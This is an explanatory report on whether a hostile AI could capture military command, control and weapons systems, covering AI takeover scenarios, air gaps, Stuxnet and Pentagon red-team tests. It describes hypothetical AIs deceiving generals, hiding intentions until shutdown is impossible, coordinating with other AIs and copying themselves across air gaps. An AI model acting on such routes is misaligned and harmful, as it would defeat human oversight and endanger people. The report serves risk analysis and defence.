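# Could a Hostile AI Capture Armed Forces? The Vulnerability of Military Command, Control and Weapons Systems

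## What would it take for a hostile AI to capture an armed force?

Commanders direct armed forces through command and control (C2), which consists of people, procedures and communications. A commander decides, a staff turns the decision into orders, radio and data links carry the orders, and crews act on them. States with nuclear weapons have a special system for them, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It consists of the sensors, links, facilities and procedures that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. Computers do much of the work in C2 and a growing share of it in NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) reports that the American nuclear system is moving from analog to digital equipment, which makes it faster and more resilient but creates new weaknesses in the cyber, space and electronic domains.

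That dependence worries people who study the risks of advanced AI, because an AI system that set out to overpower people would not need to build an army if it could take over an existing one. Capture here means gaining the ability to direct a force's weapons or units against their owner's will. This is different from breaking a force, which is usually easier. "Hostile" describes what such a system does, not whether it feels malice or anything else.

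Positive control ensures that weapons work when properly ordered, and negative control ensures that they do not work otherwise. An attacker can sabotage weapons by disrupting positive control alone, but capturing them requires defeating negative control while keeping the weapons in working order. Another barrier is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks. For weapons with some autonomy, a human in the loop must approve each engagement, a human on the loop can stop an engagement but need not approve it, and with humans out of the loop, nobody is placed to do either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) reports a concern among its science advisers that having a human in the loop of nuclear command may be necessary but not sufficient.

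### Who makes the claim, and how far it rests on captured weapons

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) probably makes the case most plainly. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asks only whether AI systems could win if they turned on people, not why they might. He assumes systems about as able as a person working remotely from a computer, rather than superintelligent ones, and calculates how many could run. By his figures, a developer uses 10^30 computing operations to train the first such system, and each copy needs 10^14 operations a second to run. The same amount of computing could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

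Copies of an AI on servers have no physical force of their own, and people could unplug the servers. Karnofsky argues that the systems would first secure a base, meaning property and computers that people could not shut down, which human allies might rent for them. From there, he thinks they could build military strength by designing bioweapons, setting up factories for robots and military equipment, or infiltrating computers worldwide until they could "disable or control most others' equipment". People might already have given them drones to operate, or they might gain the use of officials' forces by threatening the officials. Seizing existing weapons is one of these routes, and he calls it only "potentially possible" if the AIs greatly outnumber the people working on cybersecurity and can coordinate with the AIs helping those people. He also summarises an older argument by the philosopher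 Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent system can hack but would overpower human militaries with new weapons that are quick and cheap to build.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario with two endings. In the darker one, an American company's AI system, Agent-5, convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and offers better ones. The generals put aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop. Chinese systems make the same case in Beijing. The two sides' AIs then negotiate a joint successor that serves neither country, and in 2030 that successor kills most people with biological weapons and hunts the survivors with drones. Nobody hacks an arsenal in this scenario; according to its own summary, the US government chooses to deploy the AI "aggressively throughout the military" because it tests well and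 because China is close behind.

Other accounts put even less weight on seizure. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a piece from Imagining the Digital Future that shares an author with *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes both sudden "rogue AI" events and a slower process in which people gradually lose their power. The slower process would not obviously require an AI to seize weapons. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control over AI. Only 12 described their outcome in enough detail for the team to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and one in large-scale war. Because the team sorted the scenarios by outcome, the counts don't show how many involve captured weapons along the way.

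Capturing an armed force is an optional step in the best-known accounts of AI takeover. Most of Karnofsky's case and nearly all of *AI 2027* would stand even if arsenals were proven very hard to seize. Proof that seizing them is easy would shorten the path to takeover in both accounts.

### The argument in premises

Taken by itself, the argument for capture runs as follows:

- Armed forces depend on software.
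- A sufficiently advanced AI could penetrate that software.
- Whoever controls the software controls the force.
- People could not recover control in time.

If all four hold, a sufficiently advanced AI could turn a force against its owner.

Armed forces depend on software, though the degree varies greatly between a rifle company and a missile-defence battery. Karnofsky bases his argument about penetration on the general state of computer security, in which holes are widespread and reasonably competent people can find many of them. That is a fair point about ordinary company servers, but military networks may be more or less secure.

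The most important step in the argument that a hostile AI could capture an armed force is the one from controlling software to controlling force, and it is usually the least well defended. An intruder who controls a message system can send an order to a crew, but the crew can ask who sent it. An intruder who breaks into a weapon's computer may still be unable to fire the weapon, because firing may require a code that the computer does not hold or two people acting together. Control of the software comes close to control of the weapon where a machine aims and fires without a crew, but elsewhere it gives the intruder only one component in an organisation full of people.

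The claim that people could not recover in time depends on who else has advanced AI. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that Kokotajlo and colleagues give "AI superpowers" to only one side, and he replays the scenario with defenders who have them too. Karnofsky had already considered such a balance of power and rejected it, because if the AIs on every side share goals that conflict with people's and are willing to coordinate, the defenders' own systems would work against them. He also doubts that warning signs would help much, because in revolutions people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning together. Both arguments could be right given their different assumptions about whether the defenders' AI works for them. Which assumption holds depends on whether AI systems from different developers would go wrong in the same way and manage to coordinate.

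### Disabling, directing, deceiving and being obeyed

Writers on this subject often say that an AI might "take over" or "hack" the military, which can mean any of four things.

Disabling a force means stopping it from working. On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack knocked out thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, run by the American company Viasat. The attack cut communications but did not enable the attackers to give orders to Ukrainian units.

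Directing a force means making its weapons or vehicles act for someone else, and there are few public examples. In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone and claimed that its specialists had taken control of it and landed it. American officials blamed a malfunction, and no public evidence has settled whether Iran took control of even this one unarmed aircraft.

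A hostile AI could deceive commanders while leaving them in charge. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on early-warning duty, saw a warning of five incoming missiles on his screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). A technical fault had produced the false warning, but a forged one would have looked the same to him. Commanders can also be misled without a hostile AI. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes how AI spread across intelligence, sensors and ordinary office tools gives leaders false confidence in the information before them.

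A captor is obeyed when people carry out its wishes, whether from fear, trust or belief that the orders are lawful. After German aircraft bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, the Dutch commander-in-chief, Henri Winkelman, told his army to lay down its arms, and nearly all of it did. The Germans had little or no access to Dutch communications and did not need any, because they had put pressure on the man whose orders the army followed. But an order to stop fighting is about the easiest to get a beaten army to obey, and it doesn't follow that Dutch regiments would have marched on Belgium if ordered to.

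Only directing a force and being obeyed by it amount to capture. Deception comes close when it leads commanders to do exactly what the deceiver wants, but the deceiver has to keep the false picture convincing and can't correct commanders who react unexpectedly. *AI 2027* combines deception with obedience. Its generals willingly hand over authority because they believe lies, so measures against intruders would do little in that story.

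### What a captor needs

To direct a force for any length of time, an AI would need four things.

A hostile AI would need access, meaning some path by which its signals could reach the weapon, the network or the people. Air gaps are meant to prevent this access.

To capture an armed force, a hostile AI would have to keep control after people discovered it. Once a ship's officers notice that the ship is not responding to their commands, they can cut links, pull power, switch to manual operation or, at worst, ask someone to sink it. "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an AI called Agent-5 that could plausibly attempt an open coup in late 2027 but holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug".

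A hostile AI would need authority as well as the ability to deliver orders. It would need valid codes for the machines that check for them, and human obedience wherever people decide whether to carry out an order.

A hostile AI would also need to maintain the force it captured. A warplane can fly for some hours before it needs a runway, fuel and a ground crew. Launchers need reloading, and radars break down. At present people do nearly all of this work, and they can stop doing it.

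Because a lasting capture needs all four of these together, failure at one can be enough to defeat it. If an AI had an 80 percent chance of securing each, and the chances were independent, it would secure all four about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 50 percent each, the figure drops to about 6 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and assuming independence favors the defender, since a system capable of breaking in might also be capable of persuading a commander. But even if the chances aren't independent, the chance of securing all four can't exceed the chance of securing the least likely one, so a defender can make lasting capture nearly impossible by making any one of them nearly impossible.

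Some purposes don't require everything on the list. Disabling a force takes access and a little time, but no authority or upkeep. An AI that people obey gets its upkeep from those same people. The most worrying case is a single nuclear salvo, which needs no refuelling or reloading and requires control only until the missiles have launched. It takes almost nothing beyond access and authority, which is one reason nuclear forces place so many checks on the authority to launch.

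### RAND's test of the extreme case

The most systematic attempt to work through such a scenario is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing every human being, not whether it would try, and counted nothing less as extinction. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate in turn.

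The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes passages in which the team examined three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately put AI models into the decision chain. An AI might deceive the people who hold authority, either with "soft" disinformation about an adversary's intentions or with "hard" manipulation of technical data and signals. Or an AI might gain unauthorized control, which the team connects with a future in which nuclear safeguards are weak and expects to happen through cyber rather than physical interfaces. The quoted passages present these as alternatives, although The Sociable's own summary reads as if an AI would need all three. This makes defence harder, because blocking one route leaves the other two open.

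RAND found that in all its scenarios, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems (such as the means to launch nuclear weapons), the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. If it lacked any one of these, it would fail. An AI trying to capture an armed force would have overlapping needs, although RAND's maintenance requirement is stricter because an AI that killed everyone would have no one left to repair its systems.

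Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that an AI could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it used all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the nine nuclear-armed countries, because the population is too large and dispersed to target. Burning the most fuel-dense places on the planet would raise less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Vermeer's team was less confident in ruling out extinction from pathogens or certain industrial greenhouse gases.

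The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, replied that extinction is the wrong threshold. It argued that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects, and instead show enough strength that the rest stop resisting. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or roughly 0.01 percent, before the Dutch surrendered. An AI that had gained that kind of control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace. The Observatory also objected that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods. One commenter beneath the reply answered that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, and that losing control to an AI does not make nuclear weapons deadlier. Both of the commenter's points are fair to RAND, but they also show how narrow its question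 was.

Vermeer's team assumed the AI could launch 12,000 warheads and worked out what they could do. The finding that some people would survive therefore concerns blast, fallout and soot, and does not show that the weapons are secure against capture. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, the full report treats deception of the people with authority and unauthorized control of the weapons, two of the three nuclear routes, as serious risks, and stops short of calling them existential only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

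## How much do weapons and command systems depend on networks, and do air gaps isolate them?

Computers enable nearly every function of American weapon systems, from keeping a pilot's oxygen steady to intercepting missiles, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO audits federal programs for the US Congress. When one of those computers stops, the effect depends on the function it supports, which matters to anyone trying to capture the weapon. Some functions fail safe, meaning the weapon does nothing dangerous without them. Losing others makes the weapon useless or, in the case of an aircraft's flight controls, destroys it.

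### What the software does

Combat aircraft came to depend much more on software between 1960 and 2000. *Critical Code* (National Research Council, 2010) gives figures from Pentagon advisers for the share of each aircraft's functions performed by software: 8 percent for the F-4 in 1960, 45 percent for the F-16 in 1982 and 80 percent for the F-22 in 2000. *Joint Strike Fighter* (Sullivan, 2012), GAO testimony to Congress, put the F-35 at more than 24 million lines of code. About 9.5 million were on board, roughly three times as many as in an F-22, and the rest ran elsewhere, partly in logistics software. These figures are old, and a line count is a better measure of how hard software is to build and check than of how much the aircraft depends on it.

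An F-35 carries more than one flight-control computer because it can't stay in the air without them, but it can fly without its combat software. AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays* reports that when an upgrade ran late, the Pentagon accepted jets without combat-ready software and kept them for training. If a weapons-release system fails, the bomb normally stays on its rack, because it needs the right signals to be released.

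Each of the US Navy's Zumwalt-class destroyers runs all its functions on one shared computing system, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. MarineLink's *Raytheon Zumwalt-class Destroyer Software Development Program* reports a figure from Raytheon, the system's builder, of more than 6 million lines of software. Walsh (2008), in *Naval Systems*, describes the aim as "any role, any station" control, so that sailors don't need a separate console for each job. The ship drifts if its engine controls fail, and if its combat system fails it can still sail but can barely defend itself. GAO notes that the Navy has sought smaller crews for decades, partly because it expected automation to take over manual tasks. A smaller crew has fewer people to run the ship without its computers.

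A missile battery needs much less computing, but depends on it just as heavily. An American Patriot air-defence battery consists of a radar, a control station, several launchers and their support vehicles, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. The US Army's *Field Manual No. 44-85* describes a Patriot control computer with two processors running at up to 6 megahertz and 512K of main memory, far less than a phone has today. Without that computer, the battery can't guide an interceptor to its target, so the launchers don't fire. This doesn't endanger passing airliners, but it leaves whatever the battery was defending unprotected.

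Headquarters software is closer to office software. Staffs use it for maps, plans, messages and reports of where units are, and much of it runs on ordinary computers. A headquarters that loses it can fall back on voice radio, paper maps and couriers, but will work much more slowly. The National Research Council identified a separate danger in the speed of modern systems, which can carry out a decision electronically at once. An error or a compromise can then do damage before a person has time to react.

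Firing functions mostly fail safe, so crashing a Patriot's computer only disables the battery. To capture the battery, an intruder would have to keep the computer, the radar and the links between them working.

### How networks are layered, and how data crosses between them

Armed forces separate their networks by how secret the information on them is. The United States runs one network for unclassified business, another (SIPRNet) for material up to secret, and a third (JWICS) for top-secret intelligence. The classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet, but they span the world and serve many users, so an intruder who gets inside one may be able to reach much of it before meeting another barrier.

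Information still has to move between the layers, because a secret plan may depend on an unclassified weather report. Some of it passes through guarded gateways, which check each file or message against a set of rules and let through only the permitted kinds. Some gateways let data travel in only one direction. People also carry data across on discs and USB drives. Technicians plug laptops into weapons to diagnose faults, and software updates arrive from contractors whose own networks connect to the internet. Mobile systems connect by radio and satellite.

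Weapons often have more connections than their owners realise. GAO found that some share networks with logistics and personnel systems, and that a weapon without a direct network connection may still rely on an electrical system that connects to the public internet. Many officials told GAO that sharing networks with less protected systems puts weapons at risk. GAO also reported DOT&E's warning that any exchange of information is a potential way in. Military testers had already shown that the risk was real by taking control of some weapons under development.

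A system's isolation can also change from week to week. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, suggest that nuclear-powered submarines, considered secure when submerged, could be more exposed to automated attacks while docked for maintenance. This is a forecast, and they cite no case of it, but the general point seems right because outside technicians, equipment and software come aboard in a dockyard that would not at sea.

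### The 2008 infection of American classified networks

William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, gave the first official account of a 2008 breach of US military networks in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). It began when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Its code, which Lynn attributed to a foreign intelligence agency, copied itself onto a US Central Command network and spread unnoticed through unclassified and classified systems. In *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, a Pentagon news report, he explained that someone had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Until then, he said, the department had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

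The worm, agent.btz, also reached the top-secret JWICS network, according to Washington Post reporting discussed in the blog post *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks*. Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* reports that the military's clean-up, called Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months and helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. The Pentagon banned removable storage and later lifted the ban. The blog post notes that even after the ban, Chelsea Manning, the soldier who leaked to WikiLeaks, allegedly used removable media to carry out entire databases.

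The worm's origin remains uncertain. Early press reports mentioned suspicions of Russia, while the title of the Brookings piece refers to insiders who doubted that a foreign spy service was behind it. A security adviser quoted by SecurityWeek called agent.btz an unsophisticated variant of a known worm and said a change of settings would have stopped it. If he was right, the episode is more worrying for defenders, because an ordinary worm crossed the air gap around some of the world's best-funded networks.

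There is less evidence that anybody controlled the worm after it got in. Lynn called it a digital beachhead from which data "could be transferred" to foreign servers. Threatpost goes further and says that data was transferred. Neither describes anyone using the worm to issue orders to American units or operate a weapon. It stayed for more than a year in networks that carry military plans, and the known harm was a very expensive clean-up and, possibly, the loss of secrets.

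### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, by contrast, was a worm built for sabotage. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. A Belarusian security company identified it in June 2010. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility.

A person or a portable device carried the Stuxnet worm across the plant's air gap, but the public record doesn't settle who or what. The Center for Internet Security's *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying* says investigators found evidence that someone physically installed it on the equipment. Researchers at the security company Symantec analysed the worm and traced the infections they could follow to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which would fit an unwitting contractor having carried it in. Either way, the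 plant's isolation failed because it needed outside people and files to run.

The earliest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007, so the operation ran for at least two and a half years before its discovery. It isn't publicly known how long the worm was on any particular machine at Natanz. The worm changed how the centrifuges ran while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

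Stuxnet's makers had only limited control over it once it was released. Copies on connected computers tried to contact outside servers, and copies on the same local network could pass newer versions to one another. Symantec concluded that the makers put everything needed for the sabotage in the worm itself because they did not expect the target machines to have an outside connection. They could do this because they knew in unusual detail what equipment the plant used and what they wanted to happen to it. To change the attack, they had to release a new version and wait for it to reach the plant.

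### What other malware built to cross air gaps has in common

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of malware then known to have been made for air-gapped networks, including agent.btz. The oldest and newest were 15 years apart. All 17 ran on Windows, used USB drives to cross the gap and were designed for espionage, and at least one also carried out sabotage. ESET attributed all of them to the kind of well-resourced, persistent groups that usually work for states.

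About half of the malware programs could only send information out. Their operators could not update them or give them new commands, so the programs carried out a fixed list of tasks, usually finding and stealing files. The others could receive commands on a USB drive that somebody later carried in, but most understood only a few simple ones, such as stealing files that matched a pattern. Some of the operations had no internet-connected component and apparently relied on a collaborator on site.

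Laboratory researchers have shown many stranger ways to pass data across an air gap, including a long series from Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. ESET found no publicly analysed attack that had used one. In a later case, described in TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, a group called GoldenJackal used the older method, USB drives, to steal from isolated government systems in Europe on at least three occasions.

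This evidence is biased because it covers only tools that someone discovered. As ESET acknowledges, security companies receive no data from isolated computers, and several of the 17 ran for years before anyone exposed them. A more capable tool might still be undiscovered. The spies may also have wanted only files and never tried anything harder, so the lack of live control may reflect their aims as much as the strength of the air gap.

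### What an air gap does

An air gap slows an intruder's entry and makes live control difficult afterward, so it hinders directing a force much more than sabotaging one. A saboteur can write the instructions in advance, as Stuxnet's makers did, and needs no further contact with the machine. Someone directing ships or batteries in a war has to track the enemy's movements, choose new targets, and respond if a crew starts pulling cables. If each exchange depends on someone carrying a USB drive into the building, new orders will arrive too late to affect the battle.

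This protection is weakest when the captor needs only one prepared action. An intruder could in principle write the commands for a salvo at fixed targets in advance, as with sabotage, but would still have to satisfy every check on firing. An AI might also avoid the delay by sending a copy of itself, or a smaller model, across the gap to make decisions there. Frontier models need far more computing power than a typical weapon contains, so a server at a headquarters would be a more plausible host than a missile battery. None of ESET's 17 cases resembles this, but most predate the AI systems that would make it worth trying.

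Much of an armed force can't use an air gap. A drone, a warship at sea or a dispersed missile battery has to receive orders by radio, and a radio data link is a network connection. These systems rely instead on encryption, codes that prove who sent a message, and limits on what a message can contain. A submerged submarine receives its orders over very-low-frequency radio at about the speed of an old teleprinter, which leaves little room to smuggle in software, and a crew reads each order before acting on it. But a drone's control link lets its owner steer the aircraft from moment to moment, and an intruder who defeated the encryption could do the same.

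An attacker may not need to enter the weapon itself, since GAO notes that weapons depend on outside systems for navigation and command, and that an attack on those systems can make a mission fail. This dependence is growing in air defence. DOT&E reports that in October 2019 the US military simulated an engagement to test whether Patriot could launch using data from THAAD, a separate missile-defence system. The Army is now moving its air and missile defences onto IBCS, a network that will connect radars and weapons wherever they are, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which helps develop it (GTRI, 2025). A battery that can fire on data from distant radars defends a larger area, but false data from any of those radars could also reach it.

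### Old, incompatible systems as a barrier

An intruder who could capture one battery or ship would still have to repeat the process many times to capture an armed force. Militaries keep equipment for decades, and a 1980s radar, a new drone and a frigate bought from another country may share almost no software. The intruder would have to study each one in detail and find a separate way into it. Stuxnet, for example, was made to damage one particular kind of industrial equipment. By Symantec's count, it had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, but it left the industrial equipment attached to nearly all of them unharmed because that equipment was of a different kind.

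Standardization saves money and time, but it is weakening this barrier. A Lockheed Martin representative told The War Zone that American cruisers, destroyers, smaller warships, Coast Guard vessels and foreign customers' ships now all get their combat software from one library of code. A 2021 Navy presentation, NAVSEA's *SAS2021 AEGIS and Forge*, describes that library as the foundation for a system that will connect sensors, networks and weapons across the fleet. According to Seapower's *Lockheed Martin Delivers First Integrated Combat System Enabled Baseline*, the company has since delivered the first version of the software made for that system and plans updates across the fleet every six months.

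Allied forces share equipment too. Eighteen countries operate Patriot, and GAO counts more than 1,100 F-35s delivered to the United States and other buyers. Military systems also have commercial software in common. Commercial and open-source software made up 27 million lines of code, more than 42 percent of the total, in the US Army's Future Combat Systems program, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009.

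A flaw in shared code could let an intruder into many ships at once, where previously each class would have needed separate work. But the Navy can also repair the flaw everywhere in a single update, and Lockheed Martin still tailors the programs to each type of ship, so a method that works on a destroyer may not work on a cutter. Whether the fleet is safer depends largely on who finds the flaw first. If an intruder does, disabling many ships together becomes much easier, but directing them would still require authority over each ship's systems and crew.

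## What happened when testers attacked military systems?

Much of the public evidence on whether outsiders could take over American weapons comes from the Pentagon's red teams, authorized testers who attack a system as an adversary would. The Pentagon has released some of their results. The testers nearly always got into the systems, but it is much less clear what they could have done next, and for how long, against people trying to stop them.

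### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, ran a five-day exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. About 30 people from the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba who wanted to force Washington to change its policies toward those countries. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the exercise from declassified records posted by the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental collection at George Washington University.

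The team could not use its best tools because NSA lawyers limited it to commercially available equipment and software, according to Slate's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack* adds that the hackers bought their laptops in local stores, could target only unclassified government systems, and did their work in less than three months.

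The same newspaper article appears to be wrong in saying that the team penetrated computers that control electrical grids in Los Angeles, Washington and other cities. *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a declassified Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing, lists the attacks on power and telephone systems as simulated, though planners based them on weaknesses they believed were real.

The team did attack military computers. It broke into many of them, blocked services, interrupted email, and changed or removed data. Its priority targets were the National Military Command Center (the Pentagon's main war room), the headquarters for the Pacific, space, transportation and special operations, and the agency that supplies the forces. Keith Abernethy, who chose the targets, said the defenders were on the run by the third day and that the team had used only about 30 percent of what it could have. He later campaigned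 to have the records released as a warning, so he may not be neutral, but later paperwork supports his account. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily redacted set of slides, shows that technicians were still restoring systems after the exercise and that the NSA expected to need until August to finish listing the weaknesses.

Minihan (1998), then the NSA's director, testified to the Senate about the test in *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure*. He concluded that a moderately sophisticated adversary with fewer than thirty people and very little money could do considerable damage to poorly protected systems. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1998) said the result proved that the team could "deny our military the ability to deploy forces and conduct operations".

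These attacks could disable a force, but nothing in the released records describes the team sending a ship or a squadron anywhere. The team could have deceived commanders by changing data, which is the closest it came to directing anything. If the newspaper was right about the ground rules, the team reached only the command center's unclassified computers, and orders to fight travel on classified ones. The attackers in the scenario also needed people to carry out the physical attacks. Role-players hijacked a real ship at sea, and the exercise papers describe hostage-taking at satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii. Much of the record is still secret, however, so the team may have done more than the public knows.

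Unclassified computers can still matter a great deal in a war. In February 1998, in an episode known as Solar Sunrise, real intruders broke into Pentagon systems while the United States was preparing for possible operations in the Gulf. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, transportation, finance, medical care, personnel and logistics all depended on the unclassified network. The worst case officials considered was a coordinated strategic attack. The intruders were two 16-year-olds in California, possibly with a mentor abroad, and they did no serious damage. An attacker who wanted to stop an army from deploying could have done a lot through those same systems without attacking any weapons.

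### Why exercises seldom show what defenders would do next

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported a similar pattern in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). In exercises, small red teams that had little time and used tools downloaded from the internet disrupted the forces they attacked so badly that the organizers typically had to restart without the intrusion. The board concluded that the Pentagon could not be confident its critical computer systems would work against a sophisticated, well-resourced opponent, and it urged the Pentagon to protect its nuclear strike forces first.

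Restarting makes sense if the purpose is to train thousands of troops who have travelled a long way, but it prevents anyone from finding out how those troops would have coped. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has complained of the same problem. It sponsors a red team in every exercise it takes part in, but says the people in charge seldom let the troops experience realistic cyber effects. So exercises are decent evidence that an intruder can disrupt a headquarters, but poor evidence about whether the intruder could keep control once the staff fought back.

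### GAO's review of weapons under development

Exercises mostly test headquarters and networks. For weapons, the best public source is still GAO's October 2018 report, which reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017. Nearly all the major weapon programs that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could have stopped them from doing their missions. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another, a team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary could spend months or years getting in, and the difference between a few hours and a few days would hardly matter to them.

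One team took over the operators' terminals. It could see the operators' screens in real time, manipulate the system, and watch how the operators reacted. Another made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes. A basic scan caused parts of some systems to shut down, and testers had to stop one test because the scan had made the system unsafe.

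Operators often failed to notice the attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity conspicuous. When testers rebooted one system to interrupt its mission, the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. Another system's alarm detected the intruders, but it was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it. Some programs had also not fixed known weaknesses. On one system, only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment had been fixed, which officials blamed on a contractor's error.

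One system did keep out remote users, meaning attackers with neither authorization nor physical access. It failed against insiders and against "near-siders", who have no authorization but can get physically close, such as a visitor touring a warship. A hostile AI would start as a remote user in most scenarios, so it would have needed a human helper to get into that system. An AI that the force had already installed on its own network would start with an insider's advantages.

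GAO withheld the names of the weapons and many details, so readers can't tell whether "full control" meant control of a weapon or only of its computer. GAO does not describe any team firing a weapon or moving one to a new position.

### Were the tests too harsh or too gentle?

Many program officials thought their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been assessed for cybersecurity. Others doubted the test results they had seen. Officials in one program objected that the testers had more information and access than a real adversary would, and officials in another complained that testers had asked for details of the system's design.

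Test organizations and NSA officials dismissed these objections. They told GAO that real adversaries are not limited to a few days or weeks, and that giving testers a head start makes up for some of the time an adversary would spend on reconnaissance. This argument seems right for a state with a large intelligence service, and probably for an advanced AI too. It is less convincing for a weapon whose design an outsider would struggle to learn.

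GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of the weaknesses in its systems, because testing was limited. One team had just 41 hours with a system. Teams looked for the easiest way in rather than every way in, and mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. The tests did not cover counterfeit parts and generally left out industrial control equipment. One team could not attack a contractor's corporate network, although the weapon relied on it, and another could not use classified networks to reach its target.

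These limits mean that the tests undercounted the flaws, but not that they understated the danger from each one. GAO was looking at systems still in development, so the programs had a chance to fix what the testers found before the weapons reached the troops. How often they did so is not public, though the program that fixed only 1 weakness in 20 is a discouraging example.

### An F-15 component and a satellite built for hackers

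Two later efforts let outside hackers work on military hardware in public view. In August 2019, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, the US Air Force gave seven vetted researchers a unit that collects video and sensor data while an F-15 fighter is in flight. With physical access, they found flaws that could have shut it down, including some that the Air Force had tried and failed to fix after the same group tested it remotely the year before. The unit does not fly the aircraft or release its weapons, despite headlines about hacking a fighter jet.

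The Air Force's Hack-A-Sat contests, which began in 2020, went further. The early finals mostly used satellite hardware on the ground, but in 2023 five teams competed over Moonlighter, a small satellite in orbit. They got it to take photographs that its software was supposed to forbid. This is a rare public case of outsiders overriding the restrictions on a real machine, although its builders had designed it as a target and separated the contest software from the systems that kept the satellite working.

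### Have defenses improved since?

ExecutiveGov reports that DOT&E carried out more than 50 cyber assessments in fiscal 2018, and red teams found military networks harder to breach than before. DOT&E attributed this both to better network defenses and to testers having too little time to prepare the attacks that the imagined adversary would have used. It warned that its red teams were weaker than the most advanced attackers, so a good result could give commanders false confidence.

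In a March 2021 follow-up report, GAO found that weapon programs had better access to cybersecurity experts and were running more assessments. But three of the five contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them.

By fiscal 2022 DOT&E judged that American cyber defenses were improving but still falling behind potential adversaries' ability to attack. In the following year's tests, "relatively simple" cyberattacks delivered by radio caused critical mission disruptions, according to a DOT&E finding quoted by DefenseScoop. A Pentagon spokesman pointed to progress on ground-based networks. Both statements could be true, which would leave ships, aircraft and missile batteries vulnerable because they have to communicate by radio.

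Some of the fiscal 2024 findings were about the testers, who lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against newer technologies, including AI and cyber warfare, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* also describes testing in commercial cloud environments as a challenge.

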